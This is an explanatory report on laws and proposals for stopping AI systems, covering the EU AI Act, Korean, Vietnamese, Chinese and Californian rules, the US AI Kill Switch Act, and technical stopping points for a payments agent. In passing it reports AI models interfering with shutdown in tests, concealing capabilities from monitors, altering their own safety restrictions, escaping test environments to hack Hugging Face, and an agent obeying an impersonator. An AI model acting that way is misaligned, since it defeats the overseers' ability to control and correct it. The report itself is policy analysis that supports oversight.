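A contract is the simplest way to make a promise enforceable. The bank could insist on a clause requiring the provider to suspend the agent within an hour of a request. If the provider failed, the bank could claim damages or end the contract, and the two could agree in advance which country's courts would hear the case. But a contract normally protects only those who sign it. If the agent damaged a payments company in a fourth country, that company usually couldn't sue on the clause, and the bank and the provider could agree to drop the clause at any time.

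Consumer law can apply to promises companies make to the public, because the FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers. It has already applied that idea to AI in another context, warning in a proposed policy statement that companies risk deceiving consumers if they steer a model's outputs to comply with certain state laws (Law360, *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*). A company that advertised an off-switch it had never built would be a more straightforward target, but it would be much harder to accuse a company of deception if it announced a plan to pause and later openly changed the plan. The White House has also given little sign that it expects the FTC to police the accord. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of frontier models, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA.

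People harmed by an AI system may be able to sue even if the company promised nothing. OpenAI faces a class action in California over the Hugging Face incident, based partly on the state's computer fraud law. A court could award compensation, but usually long after someone needed to stop the system.

A statute can require companies to keep their own promises, as SB 53 does with the frameworks that large developers write for themselves. OpenAI proposed taking this idea further in its June 2026 blueprint for a "reverse federalism," which would write recent and pending state laws into a federal framework (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). The White House accord leaves open the possibility that its steps will one day become law, although Trump still opposes federal legislation.

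California's method has a gap, because a developer can revise its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. The document that California can enforce may also differ from the developer's best-known policy. Anthropic says its scaling policy may serve some regulatory requirements, but it addresses SB 53's definitions of catastrophic risk in a separate compliance framework. If its promise to delay a highly capable model appeared only in the scaling policy, California probably could not penalise Anthropic for breaking it.

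## Which laws already require that an AI system can be stopped?

Few laws require anyone to be able to stop an AI system. The best known, the EU's AI Act, will require companies to build a stop button into high-risk systems from December 2027. Korea and Vietnam already let officials order a halt to a running system. China and California have narrower rules, which end a service or a licence.

### Seven instruments out of forty

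Perez looked for provisions on stopping an AI system in forty instruments that exist mainly to govern AI systems or services. They come from the United States, Europe, China, Korea, Vietnam, international bodies, standards organisations and AI companies. Perez left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as driving, and laws that only ban an output, such as a deepfake.

Perez counted provisions that let a public authority order a halt, oblige a private party to carry one out, or require that systems be built so they can be halted. Only seven instruments contain a binding provision of any of these kinds: the EU's AI Act, two Korean framework acts, two sets of Chinese measures, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act. Only the EU's act, Vietnam's law and the older Korean act provide a way to stop a system in operation.

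Thirteen of the forty entries are similar American statutes on companion chatbots, none of which requires the operator to end a conversation. Counting each one separately makes stop provisions look rarer than they are. If the thirteen were counted as a single entry, seven of 28 entries would have stop provisions. Perez also cautions that the survey does not cover every jurisdiction. It includes nothing from Kenya or Nigeria, for example, whose draft duties for providers are among the most demanding in the twenty jurisdictions covered by *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*.

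Texas has a clearer stop rule for self-driving cars than for software agents. Officials there must suspend, cancel or restrict the authorisation of an automated vehicle that is not safe to operate.

The table shows the binding provisions as they stood in early December 2026.

| Provision | Who can or must stop what | Trigger | Deadline | Penalty | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, art. 14(4)(e) | Provider builds in a stop; the deployer's overseer can use it | Overseer's judgement | None | Fines under national rules | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
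| EU, art. 26(5) | Deployer suspends its own use | Reason to think that use as instructed may present a risk | No fixed period | Fines under national rules | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU, arts. 79–83 | National authority has a system withdrawn or recalled | Authority's own evaluation | Up to 15 working days under art. 79 | Fines under national rules; authority can ban the system | Now, with little to enforce yet |
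| EU, art. 93(1)(c) | Commission has a general-purpose model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | "Necessary and appropriate" | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Now |
| Korea, Informatization Act, art. 60 | Any central agency has a developer, provider or user shut a system down | Imminent harm to life or body | None | None in the article | Now |
| Korea, AI Act, art. 40 | Science minister orders a company to end a violation | Investigation finds a breach | None in the article | Administrative fine | Now |
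| Vietnam, art. 12 | Developer and provider suspend or recall; agency can require it | Serious incident | "Promptly" for companies | None in the article | Now |
| Vietnam, art. 35 | Authority suspends or ends operation of older systems | Authority finds a risk of serious harm | None | None in the article | Until March or September 2027 |
| China, 2023 measures | Provider stops illegal content; regulator suspends the service | Illegal content; for the regulator, a serious breach or refusal to correct | "Promptly" for the provider | Depends on other Chinese laws | Now |
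| China, 2026 measures | Provider limits or stops the service; regulator can order a stop | Major security threat; for the regulator, a serious breach or refusal to correct | None | 10,000 to 200,000 yuan | Now |
| California, SB 942 | Provider revokes a licence; licensee stops using the system | Provider knows the licensee has disabled AI labelling | 96 hours for the provider | Provider: $5,000 per violation; licensee: court order and legal costs | Now |

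### The EU's stop button

Under the AI Act, a system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or credit scoring. Article 14(4)(e) requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that a human overseer can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and bring it to a halt in a safe state. The deployer chooses the overseer. The provider must describe the oversight measures in its technical documentation and in its instructions to the deployer.

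The act does not define a safe state. If an agent is stopped halfway through a batch of payments, some customers could be paid and others not, but letting it finish could send more money to the wrong accounts. The act also gives no public authority the power to press the stop button or to make the overseer press it.

Article 26(5) requires deployers to suspend their use of a system if they have reason to think that it may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions. They must also tell the national authority and the provider or distributor. But the provider writes the instructions, and Perez points out that the deployer gets no independent means of finding the risk.

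Suspension by a deployer also ends only that deployer's use of the system. If one bank suspended a faulty agent, other banks could keep using it until they found the fault themselves, or until the provider or an authority acted. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think that its high-risk system breaches the act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

A company can also take on the provider's duties without gaining the provider's controls. If a bank put its own name on a high-risk agent, article 25 would normally make the bank the agent's provider, even though the original company still ran the model. The original company would have to cooperate, and amendments from July 2026 list what that can include, such as documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. The list doesn't include help with a shutdown, though the bank could argue that the general duty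 to assist covers it.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and postponed them. They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The provider's duty under article 20 moved to the same dates.

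The official text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives two main reasons: technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers keep up to date.

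Many systems will be exempt for longer, because a system already on the market when the duties begin doesn't have to comply unless its design changes significantly. The exemption applies to the type and model of the system, so it also covers copies sold later. A provider that lawfully sold a single copy of a recruitment system in November 2027 could keep selling identical copies for years without a stop button.

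The exemption also covers deployers, so a company using one of these older systems would not have to suspend it under article 26. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A significant redesign ends the exemption, so it may not last long for products that change often.

The Omnibus could also narrow article 14 for AI in regulated products. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where existing product law protects people at least as well as the AI Act, so that parts of the act need not apply. Most of the act no longer applies to machinery, so the stop requirement for a factory robot will come from machinery law. The Commission must bring that law into line with the AI Act by August 2028.

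### What European authorities can order now

National market surveillance authorities, which check that products on sale are safe and lawful, have had powers over AI since 2 August 2026. An authority must evaluate a system if it has "sufficient reason to consider" that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 79*). If it finds a breach of the act, it must require the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall the system. If the company does not do enough, the authority must act itself, for example by banning or recalling the system.

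These powers can affect a system that is already running, because the act's definition of a recall includes disabling a system's use. If the Commission finds one country's measure against a non-compliant system justified, every EU member state must restrict that system.

Under Article 82, if a high-risk system complies with the act but is still dangerous, the authority must make the company remove the risk. Under Article 83, the authority can restrict or recall a system if the company doesn't fix formal failures, such as missing technical documentation.

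The postponement leaves these authorities with little to enforce. An evaluation under article 79 tests whether a system complies with the act, but few duties apply to recruitment or credit-scoring systems until December 2027. Article 82 may not help, because the Omnibus also postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk.

Authorities can still act against prohibited systems and against dangerous systems that break the transparency rules. A recital in the act, as published by the legal documentation site Springlex (2024), lists both alongside high-risk systems. For now, an authority may find it easier to withdraw a dangerous chatbot that poses as a human than a dangerous recruitment tool.

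The Omnibus did strengthen one authority, the European AI Office, which now supervises most systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. It can inspect the provider's premises in the EU, have a system withdrawn or recalled, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until the company complies. The Future of Life Institute's text lists several exceptions, including critical infrastructure and systems that financial institutions provide. These powers cover a bank's AI supplier, but the bank itself remains under national supervision.

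The EU's strongest stop power in force applies to general-purpose models, and the postponement does not affect it. Under article 93(1)(c), the Commission may request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Perez explains that the request is binding despite its name, because the Commission can fine a provider that refuses.

The European Commission's *Article 93* sets a loose test for requesting a model's withdrawal, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can ask for measures to reduce a model's risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider first. The article sets no deadline for the provider to act, so the speed of a withdrawal would depend on the terms of the request.

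### The voluntary promise in the Code of Practice

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models make a similar commitment. Under Measure 4.2, if a model's systemic risks are not acceptable, they must keep it off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary. Systemic risks under the code include loss of control, such as losing the ability to shut a model down.

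The signatory decides whether the risk is acceptable, as with the companies' own safety frameworks. If it decided that a model that resisted shutdown was safe enough to sell, Measure 4.2 would not require it to withdraw the model. The Commission could disagree and use article 93.

The code also has less legal weight than a harmonised standard. The European Parliament notes that a company is presumed to comply with the act if it follows a harmonised standard, but not if it follows the code. However, the Commission must take a company's commitments under the code into account when setting a fine.

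### Emergency powers in Korea and Vietnam

Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization has included an emergency shutdown power since 2020. Under article 60, the head of any central government agency can ask a developer, provider or user to activate a shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. The agency can act on its own view of the danger, without waiting for the company to report a problem.

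The same article does much less to ensure that a system can be shut down. It lets the science minister publish minimum safety measures, including an emergency shutdown function, but the minister can only recommend that companies adopt them. A company that never built the function might argue that this gave it good cause to refuse. Korea's newer AI act funds research into how the shutdown could work, which suggests that the technical side is still unsettled.

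Perez doubts that article 60 would work in an emergency, because it spreads the power across the central government and creates no dedicated body to use it. An agency could address its request to the developer, the provider or the user, and no rule determines which of them should act first. If a hospital's AI system began giving dangerous instructions, the health ministry and the science ministry could each wait for the other to act.

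The newer act, in force since January 2026, adds a power for the science minister to order a company to stop or correct any breach of its safety duties that an investigation finds. These duties include managing risk and, for high-impact AI, assigning people to oversee the system, but they don't mention an off-switch. Perez counts this as a stop provision because a company might have to stop offering its system in order to comply. The minister could not use the order against a company that had met all its duties, even if its system was dangerous.

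Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, divides responsibility more clearly than any other national instrument in the survey. After a serious incident, the developer and provider must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. Deployers and users must record and report the incident and help resolve it. A government agency can also require a suspension or recall when necessary, without waiting for the company to fail to act.

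But it has to wait for a serious incident. Article 35 allows earlier action when the authority finds a risk of serious harm, but only against systems that were already running when the law took effect. That power ends with the transition period, in March 2027 for most systems and September 2027 for those in healthcare, education and finance. If officials discovered a dangerous flaw in an agent launched in April 2026, neither article would let them suspend it before a serious incident occurred.

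### Stopping a service in China and a licence in California

China's provisions for stopping AI systems come from its system of information control. Under the 2023 measures on generative AI, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the cause and report to the authorities. The provider might correct the cause by retraining the model while the service keeps running. Regulators normally begin with a warning, public criticism or an order to correct the problem, and suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

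The 2026 measures, in force since 15 July, cover services that imitate human interaction, such as AI companions. A provider that discovers a major security threat must limit the service's functions or stop it. Providers must also plan how to close a service down securely, and notify users before it ends. App stores must refuse or remove apps that break the rules. The highest fine is 200,000 yuan (around $30,000), for violations that harm someone's life or health. A large company could easily afford this, so the threat of losing the service is probably the stronger incentive.

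California's SB 942, the AI Transparency Act, has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires certain AI-generated content to carry a disclosure of its origin. If a provider learns that a licensee has altered a system so that it can no longer include the disclosure, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours. The licensee must then stop using the system, though other licensees can continue. The state's attorney general or a local government lawyer can sue a licensee that doesn't stop.

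This is the shortest fixed deadline in any of the seven instruments, and it applies to a missing label. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act address much more serious dangers, but they require reports and give nobody the power to halt a model. Congress has not given federal officials that power either, though a bill from July 2026 would.

### Evidence, confirmation and restarting

Most of these provisions depend on what the company knows and chooses to disclose. Perez finds only two danger-based triggers that do not depend on the regulated company's judgement: imminent harm under Korea's article 60 and the risk of serious harm under Vietnam's article 35. Elsewhere, an authority generally has to establish a breach or wait for an incident. A regulator that cannot inspect a model may have to ask the provider whether its own product should be switched off.

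None of the seven instruments requires anyone to confirm that the system has stopped, either. The EU's act sets out only who must notify whom: a deployer must tell the provider and the authority, and a provider that withdraws a system must tell its distributors and deployers.

The instruments also do not specify who may restart a system or what evidence is needed. If a company was ordered to stop a system because of a breach, it can presumably restart the system once it has corrected the breach. Vietnam's agencies can require a reassessment, but article 12 does not require the system to pass it before returning to service. Korea's article 60 has no procedure for deciding that an emergency is over.

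Without a procedure for restarting a stopped system, an official may hesitate to stop one that a hospital relies on, or a company may restart one too soon. Records from the time of the shutdown would help show whether the company had fixed the fault. Only China's 2026 measures require a provider to keep such records.

### A faulty payments agent under today's law

If the bank's agent starts sending customers' money to the wrong accounts and the provider refuses to suspend it, which law applies depends heavily on where the bank is.

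In the EU, the duties to suspend or disable the agent do not yet apply. Even after December 2027 they might not cover it, because making payments, unlike deciding who gets a loan, is probably not a high-risk use. The Commission could have the underlying model withdrawn, and the act covers providers outside the EU that place models on its market, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. But this would also take the model away from every other customer in the EU, which would be hard to justify for a fault in one bank's agent.

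A Korean agency could not use the emergency shutdown, because losing money is not imminent harm to life or body. In Vietnam, the provider would have to act if the failure counted as a serious incident, and officials could order a suspension. China's two sets of measures might not help, since the agent is neither producing illegal content nor imitating a companion. California's AI Transparency Act would not apply unless someone had also disabled the agent's labelling.

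Ordinary financial law, which Perez's survey does not cover, might still allow a banking supervisor to order the bank to stop using the agent. Such an order would protect that bank's customers, but the provider could keep supplying the same agent to banks in other countries.

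## What new shutdown powers have been proposed, and who would hold them?

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) is the most detailed proposal to let US officials order a provider to shut down a dangerous model. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026. It would require the largest AI companies to keep a working off-switch and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it.

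In August, Lieu called on Congress to pass the bill before the end of the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). *AI Kill Switches*, a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, still listed it as a proposal on 12 November (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026). The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

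### Which companies would need an off-switch

The bill applies to an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A company has duties under the bill if it meets three conditions:

- It operates such a system, or a product that incorporates one.
- It offers the system to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
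- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith calls the revenue threshold "very, very high" and expects few companies to reach it. The bank in the three-country case would almost certainly have no duties under the bill, but its provider might. The threshold also counts only some of a developer's revenue, while California's counts all of it. A rich company that had just begun to sell its first large model could therefore count as a large developer in California but fall outside the federal bill.

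Whether a model meets the cost threshold depends on market prices. If the computing power for a model costs $120 million today and cloud prices fall by a fifth, it would cost $96 million and fall below the threshold. The Secretary could correct for this, because the bill requires new definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the federal body that helps protect computer networks and critical infrastructure.

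Each company would have to be able to stop inference, cut off all users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its capabilities or moving customers to an earlier version. For example, a provider might block the bank's agent from making payments but let it keep answering customers' questions. The bill doesn't expressly require companies to rehearse these measures, so they could go untested until an emergency.

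### When the Secretary could give an order

The Secretary could give an order after determining that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

- Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one.
- Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend, and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
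- Loss of control, which the bill defines as the system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

Only the second requires any harm, so the Secretary could often act before anyone was hurt, though only after an incident had happened. In the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a supporter of the bill, praises it for letting the government act on "a credible risk of catastrophic harm". In the bill, credible risk appears only in the part about what companies should be able to do, not in the part about orders.

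One of the two events that the sponsors give as reasons for the bill happened in June, when, they say, the Commerce Department had to use an export law "awkwardly" because two Anthropic models were so good at hacking. But a dangerous ability counts as an incident under the bill only if the system conceals it or uses it in a way its makers did not intend. So, based on the sponsors' account, the Secretary might not have been able to use the new power in June.

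The Secretary also has to find out about an incident, and the bill gives companies 15 days to report one. An agent could do a lot of damage in that time. Victims or the press might alert the government sooner, but if a system had hidden something from its monitors, there would be no obvious victim to complain.

### What would happen after an order

Before ordering a provider to shut down a model, the Secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but doesn't need their agreement.

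1. On Monday, the provider has to carry out the order. As soon as practicable, it must also preserve the model weights and telemetry (the data that the running system records about itself), notify users where it can, and confirm that it has obeyed.
2. The provider has until 9 a.m. on Wednesday to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The model stays off in the meantime.
3. If the provider petitions on Wednesday, the Secretary has until the following Monday to reply. Silence counts as a refusal.
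4. The provider has 60 days from the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review it.

Preserving the weights makes a shutdown reversible, which limits the harm from a mistake. The weights and telemetry may also help investigators learn what went wrong. After the provider confirms that it has obeyed, the Secretary must check, for example by inspecting the site or auditing the records. This improves on the seven binding instruments in Perez's survey, but the bill, like them, has no procedure for restarting a system. It also sets no expiry date for an order and no deadline for the court. By comparison, a restraining order that an American federal judge issues without hearing the other side normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it.

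The Secretary could order a shutdown but would have no direct means of carrying it out. The German broadcaster DW points out that the law would still rely on private companies to cooperate, so much depends on the penalties for refusing. The maximum penalty for ignoring an order is $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other breaches. At that rate, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would lose a year's revenue in 25 days. But a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day and might find it cheaper to pay than to comply. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court, where a judge could order it to comply.

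Under a separate clause of the bill, a breach caused by a technical defect does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A provider that tried to obey a shutdown order and found that its off-switch didn't work could perhaps avoid any penalty by repairing the switch within that time.

### Three cases that test the bill's reach

The bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", which is where many of the most worrying incidents so far began. If an unreleased model tried to disable its monitors inside a sealed test environment, the developer would not have to report it and the Secretary could not issue an order. The exclusion is sensible because developers run these tests to provoke bad behaviour, and having to report it every time they succeed might discourage them from looking for it.

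It is much less clear whether the exclusion for testing applies if the model escapes. The sponsors' other reason for the bill is that an OpenAI model escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, so they evidently believe the bill would cover this. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so an official could argue that the test ended when the company lost control of the model. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so the company could argue that its test was still running. Adding a sentence that ends the exclusion when a system reaches anything outside the test would settle the question.

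The bill would mostly not apply to a foreign open-weight model. Its developer might earn little from the model, and offering the weights for download is arguably not a hosted service "or other similar mechanism". A bank that ran its own copy would not be selling the model to anyone. An American cloud company that offered the model to customers would have duties only if it earned $500 million from the model, and an order to that company would stop only the copies it ran. The Secretary could widen the definitions, and when updating them must consider how developers make their weights available. Even then, an order could not recall copies in other countries.

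An American model running in a data centre abroad is the easiest of these cases, because the bill puts its duties on the company and does not limit them to servers in the United States. If the bank's provider is American and runs the agent itself, it would have to switch the agent off wherever the servers are. If a foreign partner runs the model under licence, the provider may not have the technical means to switch it off, and the Secretary's rules would have to specify whether the provider must keep that ability. The Secretary may investigate abroad only "consistent with applicable law", so American inspectors might be unable to enter the data centre to check.

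### California's second attempt

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have barred developers from training the most expensive models until they could fully shut them down. The requirement covered only copies the developer controlled. The bill gave no official the power to order an emergency shutdown, but the state's attorney general could have sued a developer that broke the law. Governor Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

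Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that Newsom returned to the idea after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which he signed on 18 September, gave state agencies until 16 November to advise on whether requiring companies to build a kill switch was feasible and would work. It did not impose that requirement itself. The order suggested that an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the state to assess AI safety, should check each switch continually. The state has until May 2027 to publish the criteria for becoming such an organisation.

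Four outside experts advised the agencies, including Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on AI alignment and regulation, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026). The resulting recommendations, which the Governor released on 18 November, go further than SB 1047. They would require companies to have independently verified plans for shutting down their models and allow the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

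The state would use this power when a company refused to contain a system itself, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). This leaves the first decision with the people who know the system best, but officials would need to know how long to wait before treating a slow response as a refusal. The recommendations improve on the federal bill's reporting deadline, since companies would have 48 hours to report instead of 15 days.

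A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. An auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient about a shutdown switch that barely works. The recommendations also suggest that state officials could assign auditors to companies, which would remove some of that pressure.

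Legislators can start turning the recommendations into bills on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to enact "real shutdown authority". A California law could apply to much of the industry, because 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based in the state, by the governor's count. It would also affect people outside California, who can't vote there.

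### The other American bills and the British refusal

Feldgoise and colleagues list two more federal proposals for an AI kill switch: Senate bill 5417 and a bill from Representative Tom Kean of New Jersey. Several members of Congress are pursuing the same idea, so a compromise text is possible, but they have not agreed on one.

The UK proposal for a kill switch was an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reported on 14 September that the government had rejected calls for one. The headline quotes an objection that a British switch would not protect Britain from superintelligences "created in the US".

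A British minister could not switch off servers in Virginia, as the objection says, but a British order could still close a data centre in Britain or make a British bank disconnect an agent. The objection is therefore a stronger argument against relying on a national switch alone than against having one. It also helps explain why a government might refuse a domestic power and still want an international agreement on human control, as the prime minister did eleven weeks later.

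### Minister, regulator, court or company

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026), an article in the national security law publication Lawfare, warns that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. The federal bill clearly gives the power to the Secretary. It also leaves the Secretary wide discretion over what to shut off and when, because it sets no minimum size for a loss of control and allows responses ranging from slowing a system to shutting it down.

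The proposals give the decision to different people:

| Proposal | Who could order a stop | When |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | A court, at the request of the state's attorney general | A developer breaks the law |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A listed incident has occurred |
| California's recommendations | State officials | An emergency in which the company refuses to act |
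| California ballot initiative | A new commission | Imminent catastrophic harm |

The initiative in the bottom row would create a California AI Safety Commission with seven appointed members required to have specified expertise, according to the Attorney General of California's *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026). The commission's powers would include issuing emergency orders, according to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office. Unlike the Homeland Security Secretary, the commission could act before an incident happened.

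A minister can decide quickly and answers to an elected leader, but may also use the power for political ends. Under the federal bill, the Secretary would decide whether an incident had occurred, choose the response and rule on the company's first appeal. The president can dismiss the Secretary at will, so the White House could pressure the Secretary at every stage before the case reached a court.

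People who worry about abuse point to the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. After the company sought assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September an appeals court upheld another, made under a different law, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Whichever court was right, a company in a dispute with the government would have reason to fear an official who could switch off its main product.

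Ranjith Raghunath of CX Data Labs sees this as a reason to leave control with the companies. He is one of six people, most of them from business, who give their views in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful*. Another, Rafael Sarim Oezdemir, objects that a company deciding whether to stop its own model has a conflict of interest. He doesn't trust governments with the power either and would give it to a new international authority. That would address both concerns, but no such authority exists, and states would have to agree to obey it.

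Mike Litvinenko, founder of the company Eximion, would divide the power to shut systems down. Laboratories would keep their own emergency stop, while a public body with technical staff could order a shutdown under a clear standard of evidence and the oversight of a court. His proposal, like the others, is a brief opinion and not a worked-out design. Its advantage over them is that the company can act within minutes, the public body can act if the company won't, and a judge can correct an order made in haste or for the wrong reasons. Ryoji Morii, another contributor, warns that if too many people share the power, nobody will use it in time. A law could reduce that danger by letting the public body act first and requiring a judge to confirm the order within a few days.

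Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to have a guaranteed shutdown capability. A voter could easily support that requirement without wanting the Secretary of Homeland Security to control the capability.

### Mistaken stops and the services that depend on a model

A shutdown order could be wrong because the incident never happened, or because a smaller measure would have been enough. Some of the bill's triggers make it easier to wrongly conclude that an incident happened. For example, someone can find that a system concealed an "intention" only by inferring what it was trying to do, and experts may disagree. An order based on a mistaken inference would stay in force throughout the appeal.

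The second kind may be more common. Feldgoise and colleagues warn that broader interventions can cause more collateral damage, and that officials need to match the measure to the incident. Officials would have to know the source of the problem, the least disruptive way to stop it, who controls that mechanism and how to tell whether it has worked. If one criminal group is misusing a model, suspending its accounts might be enough. Shutting down the whole model would also cut off hospitals, banks and software companies that have done nothing wrong.

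The bill has some protection against this. An emergency order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, and the Secretary must report to Congress on why it was necessary. The Secretary must also consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the rules on shutdown capability, but the bill does not expressly repeat that duty for emergency orders. The Secretary could therefore give an order that was proportionate to the incident without having weighed the effect on a hospital that relied on the model. The rules could require companies to keep an earlier version ready for such customers, though that would not help if the earlier version had the same fault.

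Supporters argue that off-switches will help the industry. In a statement published by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares them to the brakes that let cars go fast, and expects developers who can stop their agents to win more customers. This is plausible when the provider controls the switch, but foreign customers may be put off by a switch that an American official can order the provider to use. Under the House of Representatives bill, only the company that receives an order can contest it. If the order disabled the bank's agent, the bank would be entitled to notice where practicable, but neither it nor its government could appeal.

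## What has to be switched off, and who controls it?

An official who can order a shutdown still has to send the order to someone who can carry it out. For an AI agent, the order usually has to go to several companies, because the agent's parts run on different machines. A company can turn off a single server, but the most capable systems run across many servers (Axios, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, 2026).

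In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, who considers a local cutoff "probably technically trivial" because someone can unplug a cable. Vermeer thinks that a worldwide cutoff would be almost impossible but that local measures could be enough for the kinds of incidents that have happened so far. Even local measures work only if someone knows where the system is running.

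### The model and the program that drives it

An agent consists of a model and an ordinary computer program. The model only produces output, such as an instruction to pay a supplier €4,000. Nothing happens until the program, which holds the bank's passwords and digital keys, sends that instruction to a payment service. The program then gives the result to the model, which writes the next instruction.

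Perez points out that people can stop the program by conventional means, such as closing an account or revoking a password, regardless of what the model writes. Some models have interfered with shutdown in tests, so these controls need to be somewhere the agent cannot change them.

An agent can also obey too readily. In one case Perez describes, a stranger changed a display name to match that of an agent's owner and then gave the agent instructions. It shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. Without a reliable check on who is giving the command, an attacker can also use an off-switch against the bank.

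### Six places to stop a payments agent

Suppose the agent's provider is in the United States, the bank is in Germany and the servers are in Singapore, in a data centre owned by a local cloud company. The provider runs its model on some of the servers, and the bank rents another to run the agent's program. The agent pays suppliers in Brazil. One morning, staff notice that it is sending money to the wrong accounts. In three hours it has completed 600 of the day's 1,000 payments. Another 100 are waiting in the program's queue, and the model has not yet prepared the remaining 300.

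Perez identifies six sites where someone could intervene. The table applies them to this case.

| Site | Who has to cooperate | What a stop achieves | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Provider (US) | The model prepares no more payments | The program can still send the 100 in its queue |
| Interfaces to tools and services | Bank (Germany) or the payment service | The program loses its route to the payment service | The program may retry or find another route |
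| The program's server | Bank (Germany) or cloud company (Singapore) | The program stops, with 100 payments unsent | The program can start again on another machine, and the model remains available |
| The model's servers | Provider (US), perhaps with the cloud company (Singapore) | The model stops answering everyone who relies on those servers | The program keeps running and can send the 100 |
| The chips | Cloud company (Singapore); a chip maker or regulator if it has a means of control | Everything running on those chips stops | Work continues on other chips |
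| The power supply | Data centre operator or utility (Singapore) | Machines without backup power stop | Records of what the agent did may be lost |

None of these stops brings back the 600 completed payments. The bank would have to ask banks in Brazil to return the money, and some recipients might already have spent it. Stopping an agent also doesn't recall messages it has sent or undo changes it has made to records in other companies' systems.

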